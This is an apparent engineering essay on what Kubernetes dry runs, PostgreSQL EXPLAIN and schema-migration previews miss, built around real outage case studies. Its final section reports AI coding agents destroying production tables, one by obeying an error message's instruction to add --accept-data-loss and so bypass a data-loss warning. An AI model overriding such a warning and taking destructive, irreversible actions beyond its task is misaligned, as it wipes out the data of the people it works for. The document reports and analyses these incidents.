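The dry run succeeds because 160Mi is a valid limit. If the engineer had typed 100Mi, validation would have rejected the change, because a limit can't be lower than the reservation.

The first effect comes within seconds, when controllers replace all three pods, because editing a Deployment's containers creates new pods instead of changing the running ones. Anything the old pods held only in memory, such as a cache, is lost. Terraform would mark a comparable change with `# forces replacement`, but `kubectl diff` has no such mark, so the reader has to know which Deployment fields trigger new pods.

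The effect may not appear for weeks. Then, on a busy day, one container needs more than its 160Mi limit, and the machine's operating system kills it. While Kubernetes restarts it, the other two pods take over its traffic, which raises their memory use and may push them over the limit too. The engineer could have found this risk by checking peak memory use over the past few months in the monitoring system. An agent with read access could do the same in one query.

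A company could also build this check into the preview. Webhooks can return warnings when they approve a change, and the Kubernetes documentation gives the example of a memory request so small that the container won't start. A webhook could compare each new limit with last month's peak and return a similar warning. Somebody would have to write it, and it would cover only the delayed effects that person had thought of.

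### Deleting an object that others belong to

Kubernetes records ownership on the dependent object. In Karis's cluster, the Deployment's `ownerReferences` field names the Reconciler object as its owner. If somebody deletes the Reconciler object, a controller called the garbage collector deletes the Deployment and then everything the Deployment owns, down to the pods. By default, the API server removes the owner first and the garbage collector deletes the dependents in the background. The person deleting the owner can instead ask Kubernetes to delete the dependents first or leave them in place.

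A server-side dry run of this deletion prints one line naming the Reconciler object. The line is the same whether the object owns nothing or a hundred Deployments, because the garbage collector acts only after the storage step.

Deleting a custom resource definition, the object that makes a type such as Reconciler exist in the cluster, does more damage because it deletes every object of that type, in every team's area. LearnKube looks at the definition for `Certificate` objects from cert-manager, an add-on that obtains and renews certificates for websites. A dry run of deleting that definition would print the definition's name. The actual deletion would remove the `Certificate` objects, but by default the certificates themselves would remain, because cert-manager keeps them in separate objects. The websites would keep working at first, but cert-manager would no longer renew their certificates.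 If the certificates last 90 days and cert-manager normally renews them 30 days before they expire, the first site would fail about a month after the deletion.

Finalizers can delay a deletion further. A finalizer is an entry on an object that keeps the API server from removing it until a controller has finished a clean-up task, such as deleting a cloud database. When somebody deletes the object, the server only marks it with a deletion time. Each controller removes its entry after finishing its task, and the server removes the object once no entries remain. If a controller is no longer installed, nothing removes its entry and the deletion hangs.

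Kubernetes' built-in finalizer `kubernetes.io/pvc-protection` can delay the data loss from a mistaken deletion for weeks. It prevents a claim on a storage disk from being removed while a pod is using it. If an engineer deletes the wrong claim, `kubectl` prints that it has deleted the claim and then waits. The engineer interrupts it, checks the application and finds it healthy, because the pod still has its disk. Two weeks later, routine maintenance removes the pod. With no pod using the claim, Kubernetes completes the deletion and, under the default policy for disks it created automatically, deletes the disk with all its data. Anyone who listed the claim during those two weeks would have seen it marked as terminating.

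None of these dry runs lists the dependents. `kubectl diff --prune` comes closest, because it includes objects that an apply with the same option would delete when the manifests no longer contain them. A test in Google's copy of the Kubernetes code checks that a pod due for removal appears in the output. This would help someone who accidentally removes a file from a folder of manifests, but the output lists only the direct deletions, not the dependents that the garbage collector would delete afterwards.

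An engineer can build the missing list by fetching objects of every type and searching them for the owner's name. This dependency query works because the ownership entries are in the cluster before the deletion. It doesn't find the cloud database that a finalizer's controller is about to remove. The query is simpler for a namespace, a named section of a cluster, because deleting the namespace deletes everything in it. k8s.af's *Kubernetes Failure Stories* includes a 2021 global outage at the travel site Skyscanner that involved a template error and the deletion of namespaces.

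### Known errors in the previews

The previews so far correctly showed the object that the API server would store, but users have also reported previews that were wrong or misleading about it.

The most worrying case involves the switch from client-side to server-side apply. Red Hat, which sells its own version of Kubernetes, describes a bug in which the dry run of the switch still shows fields that the real command removes. It happens every time, and Red Hat still listed it as unresolved in November 2025. An engineer could easily run into it because the Kubernetes documentation page *Server-Side Apply* includes the dry-run option in its command for the switch.

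A milder bug affects `kubectl scale`, which changes the number of copies. In a Kubernetes bug report on version 1.34.1, a user requested three copies in a dry run, but the output still showed one. The report was open in February 2026. This bug is more likely to confuse people than to cause damage, although an agent might conclude that the command doesn't work and try something more drastic.

*kubectl diff fails to detect differences in Service objects* (jrcast, 2024) reports a more debatable failure. jrcast created a Service, which gives a group of pods a shared network address, and then added port 8080 to the live object by hand. Running `kubectl diff` with the original manifest showed no differences. A contributor explained that the command compares the live object with the result of merging the manifest into it. The merge keeps the extra port, so the two are identical.

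The empty diff is a correct forecast of `kubectl apply`, which would leave the port unchanged. But the cluster still differs from the manifest, and many people take an empty diff as proof that the two match. Somebody would discover the difference after rebuilding the cluster from the manifests, perhaps after a disaster, when whatever used port 8080 stopped working. The project accepted the report as a low-priority bug, and the discussion listed no fix as of September 2025.

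### The Reddit outage of 14 March 2023

Reddit was down for 314 minutes on 14 March 2023 after its engineers upgraded a cluster from Kubernetes 1.23 to 1.24. The team had practised the procedure well, but this cluster was its oldest and largest, and it ran the core of the site. Jayme Howard wrote the company's postmortem, which SRE Weekly's *Issue #365* recommended and iximiuz Labs' *Incident file — the Pi-Day outage (Reddit, 2023)* retells as a case study.

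Pods on different machines can reach each other only if the machines have the routes between them. On this cluster the network software, Calico, distributed those routes through a few machines known as route reflectors, which it selected by the label `node-role.kubernetes.io/master`. The Kubernetes project had been replacing "master" with "control-plane" for several versions, and the upgrade to 1.24 removed the old label. Calico's selector then matched no machines, and within minutes pods across the cluster could no longer reach each other. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting Learnings from Outages (Real-World Engineering Challenges #10)* notes that the cause was very hard to pinpoint, and that the team had to choose between looking for a fix on the spot and starting a lengthy restore.

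`kubectl diff` would not have helped, because it compares manifests with live objects, and the upgrade removed the label without anyone editing a manifest. Suppose the team had instead upgraded a test cluster and compared its machines' records before and after. They would have seen this line for each of the machines that run the control software:

```
-    node-role.kubernetes.io/master: ""
```

The line is accurate and looks like cleanup. It shows no connection to the network, and an ownership query wouldn't show one either, because the only link between Calico's configuration and the machines was a piece of text that both contained. Kubernetes also doesn't treat a selector that matches nothing as an error.

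The team could have found the problem by searching every configuration on that cluster for the old label before removing it. Someone would have had to think of doing that search and know to include Calico's settings. The team could have learned the label's name from the release notes, but not that this cluster's routing relied on it.

*Stop reading changelogs* (Morrison, 2026) opens with the Reddit outage and proposes simulating upgrades instead. A simulation runs the controllers, which no dry run does, so it could in principle show follow-on effects. But it would have caught the Reddit outage only if it included the old cluster's unusual routing settings and enough of the network for the routes to fail. A simulation of a standard cluster would probably have gone as smoothly as Reddit's earlier upgrades.

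Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, had a similar accident that a preview could have caught more easily. According to the company's *How adding Kubernetes label selectors caused an outage in Grafana Cloud Logs*, engineers accidentally added a label to a selector during a migration. Only a few pods had that label, so they were overloaded, and one environment stopped accepting new logs for about 25 minutes. The selector itself had changed, so a diff of the object would have shown the extra label. An engineer or agent who saw it could have queried the cluster for pods matching the new selector and found only a few. At Reddit, the same query before the upgrade would have returned the right machines, because they still had the label.

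## What a database's EXPLAIN says about a statement and its side effects

A database's `EXPLAIN` command shows how the database would carry out a statement and roughly how much work that would take, whereas `terraform plan` and `kubectl diff` show how a system's settings would change. People mostly use `EXPLAIN` to find out why a query is slow. It is also the closest thing to a built-in preview for a statement that deletes or alters data, but it leaves out much of what the statement would do.

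The examples below come from PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. Users write statements in the language SQL to describe the result they want, such as all orders from May, and PostgreSQL's query planner chooses how to find it.

### How the planner chooses a method

PostgreSQL can find rows in a table by reading the whole table, which is called a sequential scan, or by using an index, a sorted list of one column's values with the location of each row. Fetching a row through an index takes more work than reading it in sequence, but PostgreSQL fetches far fewer rows that way. The planner estimates how much work each available method would take and picks the one with the lowest estimate.

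It measures cost in arbitrary units, in which reading one page of the disk in sequence conventionally counts as 1. PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN* works through the sum for a test table with 345 pages and 10,000 rows, at 0.01 units for processing each row:

(345 × 1.0) + (10,000 × 0.01) = 445

Checking a condition on every row adds 0.0025 units per row, which brings the total to 470. The planner's choice then depends on how many rows it expects to match:

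| Condition | Expected rows | Method | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10,000 | Sequential scan | 445.00 |
| `unique1 < 7000` | 7,000 | Sequential scan | 470.00 |
| `unique1 < 100` | 100 | Find locations in the index, sort them, then fetch the rows | 224.98 |
| `unique1 = 42` | 1 | Fetch the row through the index | 8.30 |

PostgreSQL estimates the row counts from statistics it collects by sampling each table at random. A background process called autovacuum normally keeps the statistics current. Because the samples are random, the estimates can change after a new sample even if the data hasn't changed.

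For a statement that deletes rows, the estimated row count is the most useful part of the output. An engineer who means to delete 10 rows and sees an estimate of 7,000 has probably written the wrong condition. The estimated cost is less useful because it covers finding the rows but not deleting them. The planner leaves out the deletion work because it is the same under every correct plan and so wouldn't affect which one it chooses.

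### Running the statement and rolling it back

`EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs the statement and prints the actual times and row counts next to the estimates. In one of PostgreSQL's examples, updating 100 rows took about 1.6 milliseconds, and finding the rows took 0.14 milliseconds of that. More than 90% of the time went to work that the cost estimate leaves out.

The name makes accidents easy. `EXPLAIN DELETE` deletes nothing, but `EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE` really deletes the rows. PostgreSQL's *EXPLAIN* warns about this and recommends wrapping the command in a transaction, a group of statements that PostgreSQL saves together or not at all:

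```sql
BEGIN;
EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2019-01-01';
ROLLBACK;
```

`ROLLBACK` discards the changes. This is a more thorough dry run than the ones Kubernetes or AWS offer, because PostgreSQL does the real work on the real data before throwing the result away. But a rollback doesn't undo everything:

- *Locks.* PostgreSQL locks each row it deletes or updates until the transaction ends. Anyone else who tries to change one of those rows has to wait, so a rehearsal that takes ten minutes can block customers for ten minutes. (Changes to a table's structure can block far more, as the next section explains.)
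- *Sequence numbers.* PostgreSQL usually numbers new rows from a counter called a sequence, which doesn't go back after a rollback. If a rehearsal inserts 500 invoices, the next real invoice number is 500 higher than it would have been. This is usually harmless, but it can matter to an accountant who has to explain the gap.
- *Calls to outside systems.* A trigger is code that PostgreSQL runs automatically when a statement changes a table. If a trigger sends an email or writes to another database over a separate connection, the rollback doesn't take that back. PostgreSQL doesn't require triggers to declare such side effects, as Kubernetes does with webhooks.

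A rolled-back update also leaves unused row versions in the table. According to PostgreSQL's announcement of version 19 (2026), this kind of unused space can significantly slow queries as it builds up. One rehearsal is unlikely to matter, but an agent that rehearses a large update every hour could add to the problem.

Other effects never happen in the rehearsal because PostgreSQL never commits (saves) the transaction. For example, an engineer can tell PostgreSQL to postpone checking a rule until the commit, so that one transaction can insert an order before the customer it belongs to. Deferred constraint triggers, which enforce such rules, run only at the end of the transaction, and according to the documentation, `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` leaves them out entirely. A delete can therefore succeed in the rehearsal and fail at the real commit. Running `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE` just before the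 rollback makes PostgreSQL do the postponed checks.

No similar command exists for programs outside the database. Suppose a company copies committed changes from its customer table to a search engine and a mailing list. After the real delete, the search engine and mailing list lose the same customers, perhaps within seconds or perhaps overnight. The rehearsal doesn't show these later deletions, because changes reach those programs only after a commit.

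### A delete that ran for more than twelve hours

In June 2015, Rouvignac (2015), in *Incomplete Explain for delete*, told a PostgreSQL mailing list about a delete in a test environment. It had run for more than 12 hours without finishing when somebody cancelled it. Rouvignac then added an index on a different table, and the same delete finished in 6 seconds. `EXPLAIN` had shown the same plan and the same cost both times, beginning with this line:

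```
Delete on uniform  (cost=0.000..4,489.270 rows=57,847 width=6)
```

The difference came from a foreign key, a rule that a value in one table must match a row in another. For example, every order must belong to an existing customer. When someone deletes a customer, PostgreSQL looks for orders that refer to that customer. It then rejects the deletion, deletes the orders too (a cascade), or clears the reference, depending on how the engineer set up the foreign key. PostgreSQL does this through built-in triggers, which run once per deleted row. Without an index on the orders table's customer column, each search reads the whole orders table.

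Rouvignac didn't give the size of that table, but an illustrative calculation shows how a delete could take so long. Suppose the table has 8 million rows and PostgreSQL can scan 10 million rows a second. Each deleted row then causes a scan of 0.8 seconds. Taking the planner's estimate of 57,847 rows as the number deleted gives:

57,847 × 8,000,000 / 10,000,000 ≈ 46,278 seconds ≈ 12.9 hours

With the index, the real delete took 6 seconds, or about a tenth of a millisecond per row.

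A test on a small copy would hide the problem. If both tables had a thousandth of the rows, PostgreSQL would make a thousandth as many scans, each a thousandth as long, and the delete would take about 0.05 seconds. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, `EXPLAIN` results from a very small table also shouldn't be applied to a large one because the planner may choose a different plan. If a table fits on one disk page, the planner nearly always chooses to read the whole page rather than use an index.

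The missing index is a dormant effect of an earlier change. PostgreSQL doesn't automatically create an index on the referring column when someone adds a foreign key. Inserting new orders works well without one, because PostgreSQL looks up the customer through the customer table's index. The slowdown appears only when somebody deletes customers, which may be years later.

### Why EXPLAIN leaves out the triggers

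David Johnston replied to Rouvignac that the planner doesn't take triggers into account. A trigger can run arbitrary code, so `EXPLAIN` could show little more than that the table has some. But Johnston thought foreign keys might be an exception. Tom Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, answered that it would still be hard for `EXPLAIN` to get the plans for the queries inside those triggers. He added that `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` reports the time spent in each trigger, which is enough to identify the slow one, but conceded that this isn't much help when the statement takes too long to run.

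David Gould objected that triggers can build their SQL as they run, so nobody can know the query beforehand. Johnston replied that this doesn't apply to foreign-key triggers, whose code is part of PostgreSQL and seldom changes.

Johnston seems right about foreign keys, because an engineer can already do the missing step by hand. Jain's *explain vs auto_explain* (2024) used PostgreSQL's `auto_explain` module to log the hidden statement, an ordinary `DELETE` on the referring table with one value filled in. Running plain `EXPLAIN` on that statement shows its plan without deleting anything.

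In Jain's test, the ordinary output left out nearly all of a delete's estimated cost. Jain deleted 4 rows from a table of a million, and `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` showed an estimated cost of 8.50. The log showed a cost of 1,693 for a hidden delete, because it had to scan all 100,000 rows of the referring table. PostgreSQL ran four of these, for a total of roughly 6,800 in the planner's units, about 800 times the printed figure.

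Gould's objection is stronger for triggers that users write, and a list of triggers can also be incomplete. In 2019, after running into several slow deletes with missing indexes, Šimánek submitted a change (*Include triggers in EXPLAIN*) that would list the triggers a statement might fire. Lane didn't see the point, because `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` already gives trigger times and plain `EXPLAIN` can't determine which triggers will fire. Another developer, Andres Freund, saw some value in the change but warned that the list would omit triggers set off by other triggers. In Freund's experience, people forget indexes two or three foreign keys down a cascade more often than on tables directly linked to busy ones.

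Even so, a partial list would probably have saved Rouvignac most of the 12 hours, because it would have included the foreign key, and checking one column for an index takes a minute.

### What has changed since 2015

Plain `EXPLAIN` still leaves out triggers. The release notes for version 19, which came out in November 2026, list additions to `EXPLAIN` for disk activity, log writes and cached lookups, but none for triggers (PostgreSQL, 2026). Version 19 also speeds up foreign-key checks, but only for inserts and updates to the referring table. *Add fast path for foreign key constraint checks* (Langote, 2026) reports bulk inserts running about 1.8 times as fast. Deletes from the referenced table don't benefit, because PostgreSQL still has to search the referring table and may have no index to use.

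*Add NESTED_STATEMENTS option to EXPLAIN* (ALi, May 2026) proposes an option that would print the plan of every statement that runs inside a function or trigger. A reviewer found two ways to crash the server with the first version, and ALi fixed both. In July 2026, the project's tracker listed the proposal as awaiting review, with version 20 as its target. The option would work only with `ANALYZE`, so it would show why a delete was slow only after the delete had run. It also wouldn't show statements that a trigger runs in another database, because they execute in a separate process.

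For now, an engineer can test the delete on one row. Šimánek found the slow triggers by creating a test entry and running `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` on its deletion. In the 12.9-hour example, this would show a trigger taking about 800 milliseconds for one call, and the engineer could multiply that time by 57,847 before starting the real delete. A small test can also show a difference in speed if the tables aren't too small. De Phily (2011) complained of the same gap in a discussion titled *Seeing foreign key lookups in explain output*, and Andreas Kretschmer then timed a delete of 10,000 rows with and without the index. The plan was the same, but the trigger took 231 milliseconds with the index and 9,824 without it.

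### Deleting four rows and losing 100,000

Jain was interested in speed, but the same test reveals a worse gap. Each of the 100,000 rows in the referring table pointed to row 1, 2 or 3 of the main table, and the foreign key was set to cascade. Deleting rows 1 to 4 of the main table therefore emptied the other table completely. `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` showed only this trace of it, apart from the trigger's name:

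```
for constraint r_col1_fkey: time=46.274 calls=4
```

The 4 is the number of times the trigger ran, not the number of rows it deleted. Jain rolled the delete back. An ordinary `DELETE` would have reported success with `DELETE 4`, because PostgreSQL doesn't include cascaded rows in that count.

In a real system, the rows might be invoices attached to four old customer accounts, and the loss might go unnoticed until someone prepares the annual financial statements. By then the company may no longer have a backup from before the deletion.

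The `DELETE` names only the main table, so the statement alone doesn't show that the delete will cascade. But PostgreSQL stores every foreign key in its catalog, including whether it cascades, so an engineer or an agent with read access can look up which tables refer to the main one. A count of the matching rows in those tables would then have returned 100,000. If other tables have cascading foreign keys that point to those tables, the search has to continue until it finds no more. An agent that already has a transaction open can instead count the rows in the other tables before and after the delete, then roll back.

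### A plan that changes later

Even a correct `EXPLAIN` shows only the plan that PostgreSQL would use now. When a program sends the query again, the planner usually chooses a plan again, using the statistics it has then. According to the PostgreSQL 19 announcement, a plan can change as the data changes, and the new plan is sometimes slower.

Suppose a shop's website looks up unpaid orders, and an engineer tests the query when 100 of 10,000 orders are unpaid. As in the table above, the planner uses the index. If a payment provider fails and 7,000 orders become unpaid, the planner switches to reading the whole table. That may well be the right choice, but the query is now slower and the engineer's test results no longer apply.

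The planner can also switch plans because its statistics are out of date. *Query planner instability on large append-only table with heavy same-day inserts* describes a table that receives many new rows each day, all carrying that day's date. The planner moved from an index to a sequential scan as the statistics aged, even though the users refreshed them twice a day. Fresh statistics can also lead the planner to a slower plan. A reply to the bug report *Sudden 330x performance degradation of SELECT amid INSERTs* suggested that this had probably happened after autovacuum refreshed the statistics, and added that an occasional poor choice of plan isn't a bug.

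GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, had an outage of this kind on 24 October 2020. It had switched on automatic rebuilding of its database indexes over the weekend. According to GitLab's incident record *2020-10-24* (2020), a rebuild began at 09:12, and the outage lasted from 09:16 to 10:25. Rebuilding an index on the `routes` table had changed the table's statistics, and queries on it became much less efficient. Engineers fixed the problem by recollecting the statistics, which suggests that the planner had switched to worse plans.

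`EXPLAIN` doesn't accept a command that rebuilds an index, so GitLab's engineers could not have used it to preview the rebuild. Running `EXPLAIN` on the website's queries beforehand would have shown the old, efficient plans. The engineers could have rebuilt the index on a full-sized copy of the database and compared the plans of the busiest queries before and after. Collecting new statistics straight after each rebuild would have been simpler, and the outcome of the repair suggests it would have worked.

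PostgreSQL 19 can prevent some of these switches. Its `pg_plan_advice` extension lets engineers hold the planner to a chosen plan, and `pg_stash_advice` stores that advice and applies it whenever the query runs. `EXPLAIN` then predicts more reliably which method PostgreSQL will use next month, but it still doesn't predict speed. A plan that suits 10,000 rows may be a poor one for 10 million, and the stored advice can then keep the planner from choosing a better one.

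## What migration previews catch and what depends on live traffic

`EXPLAIN` covers statements that read or change rows, but it rejects most statements that change the schema, which is the set of tables, their columns and rules such as foreign keys. Engineers change it with schema migrations, which are files of SQL statements kept in order so that every copy of the database goes through the same steps.

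The statements are often short. This one adds a column:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN phone text;
```

This line of the migration takes a few milliseconds on a quiet PostgreSQL database, however many customers there are, but it can take a website down when the database is busy.

### Four kinds of preview

Engineers can preview a migration in four main ways:

- *Printing the SQL.* Many engineers edit a description of the tables in their program's code and let a tool work out the SQL. One such tool is Prisma, whose `prisma migrate diff --script` command compares two versions of the schema and prints the statements that lead from one to the other.
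- *Linting.* A linter searches code for known mistakes. Squawk's *Linter for Postgres migrations & SQL* reads only the SQL files. It warns, for example, that adding a constraint makes PostgreSQL scan the table and block writes during the scan.
- *Linting with live statistics.* The linter safe-migrate also reads estimated row counts, column widths and foreign keys from the production database. By default, it advises against deploying a dangerous operation on a table with 100,000 rows or more.
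- *Rehearsing on a copy.* GitLab uses a tool called Database Lab to run new migrations on a full copy of its production database.

*Database Testing* (abrandl, 2021), a GitLab design document, explains that the company's staging (pre-release) database was less than 5% of the size of production. Migrations often succeeded there and then failed in production, for example because queries timed out. GitLab therefore rehearses migrations on a writable copy of an up-to-date replica that serves no users. Database Lab makes this copy within seconds. According to GitLab's *Database migration pipeline*, the results include each migration's duration, its queries, the number of rows they changed and the growth of the database. Engineers can't merge the change until the rehearsal succeeds.

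These copies contain real customer data, so GitLab has to isolate the test machines from outside networks and restrict who can read the full output. It decided against anonymizing the data, partly because altered data would give different timings.

None of the four previews takes account of the other queries that will be running when the migration starts.

### How a five-millisecond change blocks a table for 50 seconds

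A query that reads a PostgreSQL table takes a weak lock on it, `ACCESS SHARE`, which lets other reads and writes continue. Many structural changes need the strongest lock, `ACCESS EXCLUSIVE`, which blocks all other access, including reads. A migration that makes such a change therefore has to wait for every query already using the table. PostgreSQL grants locks in the order they were requested, so any read that arrives after the migration has to wait behind it.

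Suppose a website sends 100 reads a second to its `customers` table, and the database allows 200 connections:

| Time | What happens | Effect on the website |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00:00 | A report starts a 60-second read of `customers` | None |
| 12:00:10 | The migration requests an exclusive lock, which it needs for 5 milliseconds | New reads of `customers` start to queue |
| 12:00:12 | About 200 waiting queries have used up all the connections | Pages that don't need `customers` fail too |
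| 12:01:00 | The report ends and the migration runs | The queue clears |

If the engineer had started the migration at 12:02 instead, it would have got the lock immediately and blocked reads for 5 milliseconds. The SQL, the table and the number of rows are the same in both cases.

Samokhvalov, in *Zero-downtime Postgres schema migrations need this*, shows that a schema change can block reads even on a table with a single row. One session reads the row and leaves its transaction open, a second tries to alter the table, and a third session's read then hangs. The first session is idle by then, but its open transaction still holds the lock.

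This makes table size a poor guide to the risk. When PostgreSQL adds a plain text column, it takes the same lock on a table of 500 rows as on one of 50 million and rewrites neither, so the other queries using the table matter much more. The introduction to safe-migrate, however, describes the change as safe on the smaller table and an outage on the larger one.

### Handshake's one-minute outage

*PostgreSQL and the Lock Queue* (Ringwelski and Hickman, 2017) describes an outage at Handshake, a job site for students, during a migration that created a table with a foreign key to `users`. The new table was empty, so PostgreSQL had no rows to check, but it still needed an exclusive lock on `users`. A long-running query for one of the company's automated emails was reading that table, so the migration had to wait. The database log shows more than a hundred processes in the lock queue. The site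 was down for a minute, until the engineers aborted the migration.

The printed SQL would have shown a new table and a foreign key. A linter might have suggested `NOT VALID`, which skips the scan of existing rows. Ringwelski and Hickman recommend it too, because they believe it avoids the exclusive lock. That seems doubtful, since the option still takes a short lock, according to the guide *Adding Foreign Key without NOT VALID*. Handshake's scan was instant anyway, so the migration would probably have waited behind the email query with or without the option.

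A rehearsal on a copy of the database would have finished in milliseconds, because no emails would have been going out from the copy. The safe-migrate output for a similar foreign key is more useful, because it says that the change locks both tables. GitLab's design also called for a list of dangerous locks, which could have prompted an engineer to check what else was using `users`.

Ringwelski and Hickman suggest running a read-only query on the live database just before a migration to look for long-held locks, though a new long query could still start a second later. On a busy table, a moment with no locks may never come, because some short read is always in progress. Samokhvalov suggests looking for long transactions instead, and postponing the migration if one has lasted more than a minute.

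Newer versions of PostgreSQL take a weaker lock when adding a foreign key. This lock blocks writes but not reads, so the email query would no longer hold up this migration, although a long write still could.

### Lock timeouts and their costs

Engineers can limit the damage without predicting the traffic by setting `lock_timeout`, which makes PostgreSQL cancel a statement that has waited too long for a lock. With a one-second timeout, the migration in the timed example would fail at 12:00:11, and the about 100 reads waiting by then would all run at once. *Schema changes and the Postgres lock queue* (Farries, 2024) reports that values under two seconds are common. Some linters check for the setting. For example, Sarj's *require-lock-timeout* rejects a migration that changes the schema without a timeout.

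PostgreSQL doesn't retry the cancelled statement, so an engineer or a tool has to, and each attempt blocks the table again. In Samokhvalov's example, reads normally take 0.1 milliseconds and the migration has a 50-millisecond timeout. If the migration retries without a pause, the average read takes nearly 50 milliseconds. With a one-second pause between attempts, it blocks reads about 5% of the time. A thousand attempts then take about 17.5 minutes instead of 50 seconds, which gives a long transaction more time to finish.

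Samokhvalov recommends random pauses between attempts that tend to grow after each failure, and in a test run the migration succeeded on its 12th attempt. A migration may still never succeed if long transactions follow one another without a gap. If one transaction contains several changes, a timeout on the last change also undoes the others, unless the engineer has set savepoints.

A lock timeout limits only how long a migration waits for its lock. If the migration gets the lock immediately and then spends twenty minutes rewriting the table, the timeout has no effect.

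### Honeycomb's enum change

Honeycomb, which makes monitoring software, had an outage on 3 June 2024 because a migration caused its MySQL database to rewrite an entire table. The migration changed an enum, a column that accepts only values from a fixed list.

According to Honeycomb's *US Production site is down* (2024), customers in the US region couldn't query their data for 20 minutes, and the company lost less than 0.1% of the data they sent. Waiting operations used up all the database connections, so the engineers struggled to connect and cancel the migration. By the time they connected, an automated system had switched to a standby database.

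Honeycomb's *Making Room for Some Lint* says migrations normally go through automated tests and a code review, then run in at least four smaller environments before production. The enum migration had succeeded on the smaller databases. Two earlier changes to the same enum had also gone well, probably because they only added values. The follow-up gives an example of a risky change, removing D from a list of A, B, C and D. MySQL can usually add a value at the end of the list without touching existing rows, but it copies every row to remove D.

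After the outage, a Honeycomb engineer tried a linter called Atlas, which passed the same kind of change because it ran the statement on an empty database. The engineer then found that a MySQL statement can specify how to make the change. `INSTANT` changes only the table's description, `INPLACE` avoids copying the data, and `COPY` copies it row by row while blocking writes. If a statement specifies `ALGORITHM=INPLACE` and MySQL can't make the change that way, it returns an error, even on an empty table.

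Honeycomb now requires every `ALTER TABLE` statement to specify a method other than `COPY`, unless an engineer overrides the rule. This also protects production, because MySQL would reject the statement there if it couldn't use the specified method, instead of starting to rewrite the table. When the follow-up appeared, the check had not yet caught a real problem, but Honeycomb has only a few troublesome migrations a year.

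The printed SQL for this migration would have shown only a different list of values. A rehearsal on a full-sized copy would have revealed the slow rewrite, even with no traffic. A linter with live statistics could also have flagged the table's size if it had a rule for enums, though safe-migrate supports only PostgreSQL. Honeycomb's outage was easier to predict than Handshake's because a table's size changes slowly, while Handshake's outage depended on an email query that happened to be running when the migration started.

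Table size and live traffic both contributed to a disruption at GitHub, which hosts software code. A migration of a large table on 4 May 2026 ran for several hours without trouble, but as traffic rose towards its weekly peak, the combined load used up the database's connection capacity (GitHub, 2026). The disruption lasted 66 minutes, and at worst about 1.3% of requests failed. A full-sized rehearsal might have shown that the migration would still be running at the peak, but not how much load the database could take. GitHub is adding controls that slow a migration when the database is busy and pause it when response times or connection use pass a safe limit.

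### Effects that appear after the migration has finished

Suppose an engineer drops the column `tax_region` on 3 June after searching the website's code and finding no use of it. On 1 July, a monthly invoicing job in another project tries to read the column and fails. The linters can warn about the drop, and safe-migrate marks it as irreversible if the table contains any rows, but the same warning appears for columns that nobody uses. A rehearsal would not reveal the problem either, because it runs the migration but not the invoicing job. To find the job, the engineer would need to know which programs use the column, which is what lineage queries, discussed later, address.

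The failure comes much sooner if the main application still uses the column. Many applications access their database through an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that turns program code into SQL. GitHub (2025) reports that on 5 August 2025 it dropped a column that its code no longer used directly but its ORM still included in some queries. The resulting errors affected about 4% of web and API traffic at their peak. GitHub repeated the mistake on 27 August with a table used by Copilot, its AI coding assistant, and an average of 36% of Copilot requests failed. It then temporarily blocked all column drops.

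Application code can depend on other parts of the schema too. According to GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests and Issues* (2026), a migration removed an index that a query setting still referred to by name, and some users' queries failed. Even if the new code is correct, servers usually switch to it gradually, so for a while some still run old code that sends queries written for the old schema.

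Another delayed failure at GitHub came from an incomplete migration. Engineers had widened the identifiers in one table from 32 to 64 bits because the numbers were running out, but they left a related lookup table at 32 bits. Both tables worked until 6 May 2026, when the identifiers passed the largest number the lookup table could hold. For nearly four hours, almost every attempt to start a new review thread on a pull request (a proposed code change) failed. A preview of the first migration could have been correct about the table it changed and still missed the problem in the lookup table.

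Undoing a migration doesn't necessarily restore the data. Many migrations come with a reverse version, but the reverse of dropping a column just adds back an empty column. GitLab's `db:check-migrations` job runs the reverse and compares the resulting schema with the original. It compares only structure, so a column that comes back without its values passes. The old values are then only in a backup. Restoring the whole backup would discard everything customers have done since, so an engineer has to extract that one column and merge it into the current table.

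### Expand and contract

Engineers can avoid many of these failures by splitting a change into steps that work with both the old and the new application. This method is called expand and contract. To rename the column `phone` to `mobile`, an engineer would do the following:

1. Add `mobile` and leave `phone` in place.
2. Release an application version that writes to both columns, then copy the existing numbers across in small batches.
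3. Release a version that reads `mobile` but still writes to both.
4. Once nothing reads `phone`, stop writing to it.
5. Drop `phone`.

If a release goes wrong before step 4, the engineer can return to the previous version without losing new phone numbers. The migration tool pgroll, which Farries describes, helps by making the old and new schema versions available to applications at the same time.

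The main drawback is that a one-line rename takes several releases over days or weeks. The two columns can also end up with different values if a forgotten program writes to only one of them. Copying the data also adds load, which on a large table can cause the kind of trouble GitHub had on 4 May.

The last step is still a column drop, so the engineer has to wait until everything that reads the column has had time to run. A week is too short for a monthly job. It is safer to rename the old column and drop it five or six weeks later. The invoicing job would still fail on 1 July, but the data would still be there, so the engineer could fix the job by restoring the column's name.

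### An agent that dropped 87 tables

These methods depend on whoever runs the migration taking the warnings seriously. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026), who leads the team behind Prisma's ORM, describes an AI coding agent that dropped 87 tables during a task that called for changing one field in the schema. The agent's settings file contained the address of the production database, and the tool didn't check whether that was the intended target.

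Madden blames the wording of the tools' warnings. When nobody is there to answer a prompt, the command stops with an error that includes instructions for bypassing it: "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings". In Madden's account, the agent followed those instructions because it was trying to make the command succeed. The preview had correctly detected that the change would destroy data. Madden calls such accidents tool failures rather than agent failures, but an agent that reads "data loss" and continues has also made a serious mistake.

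*Incident 1676* (AI Incident Database, 2026) records a different accident, in which a database hosted by Supabase lost 22 tables, not 87, on 28 July 2026. The agent, Claude Opus 5, had run a different command, `prisma migrate diff`, which normally only prints the difference between two schemas.

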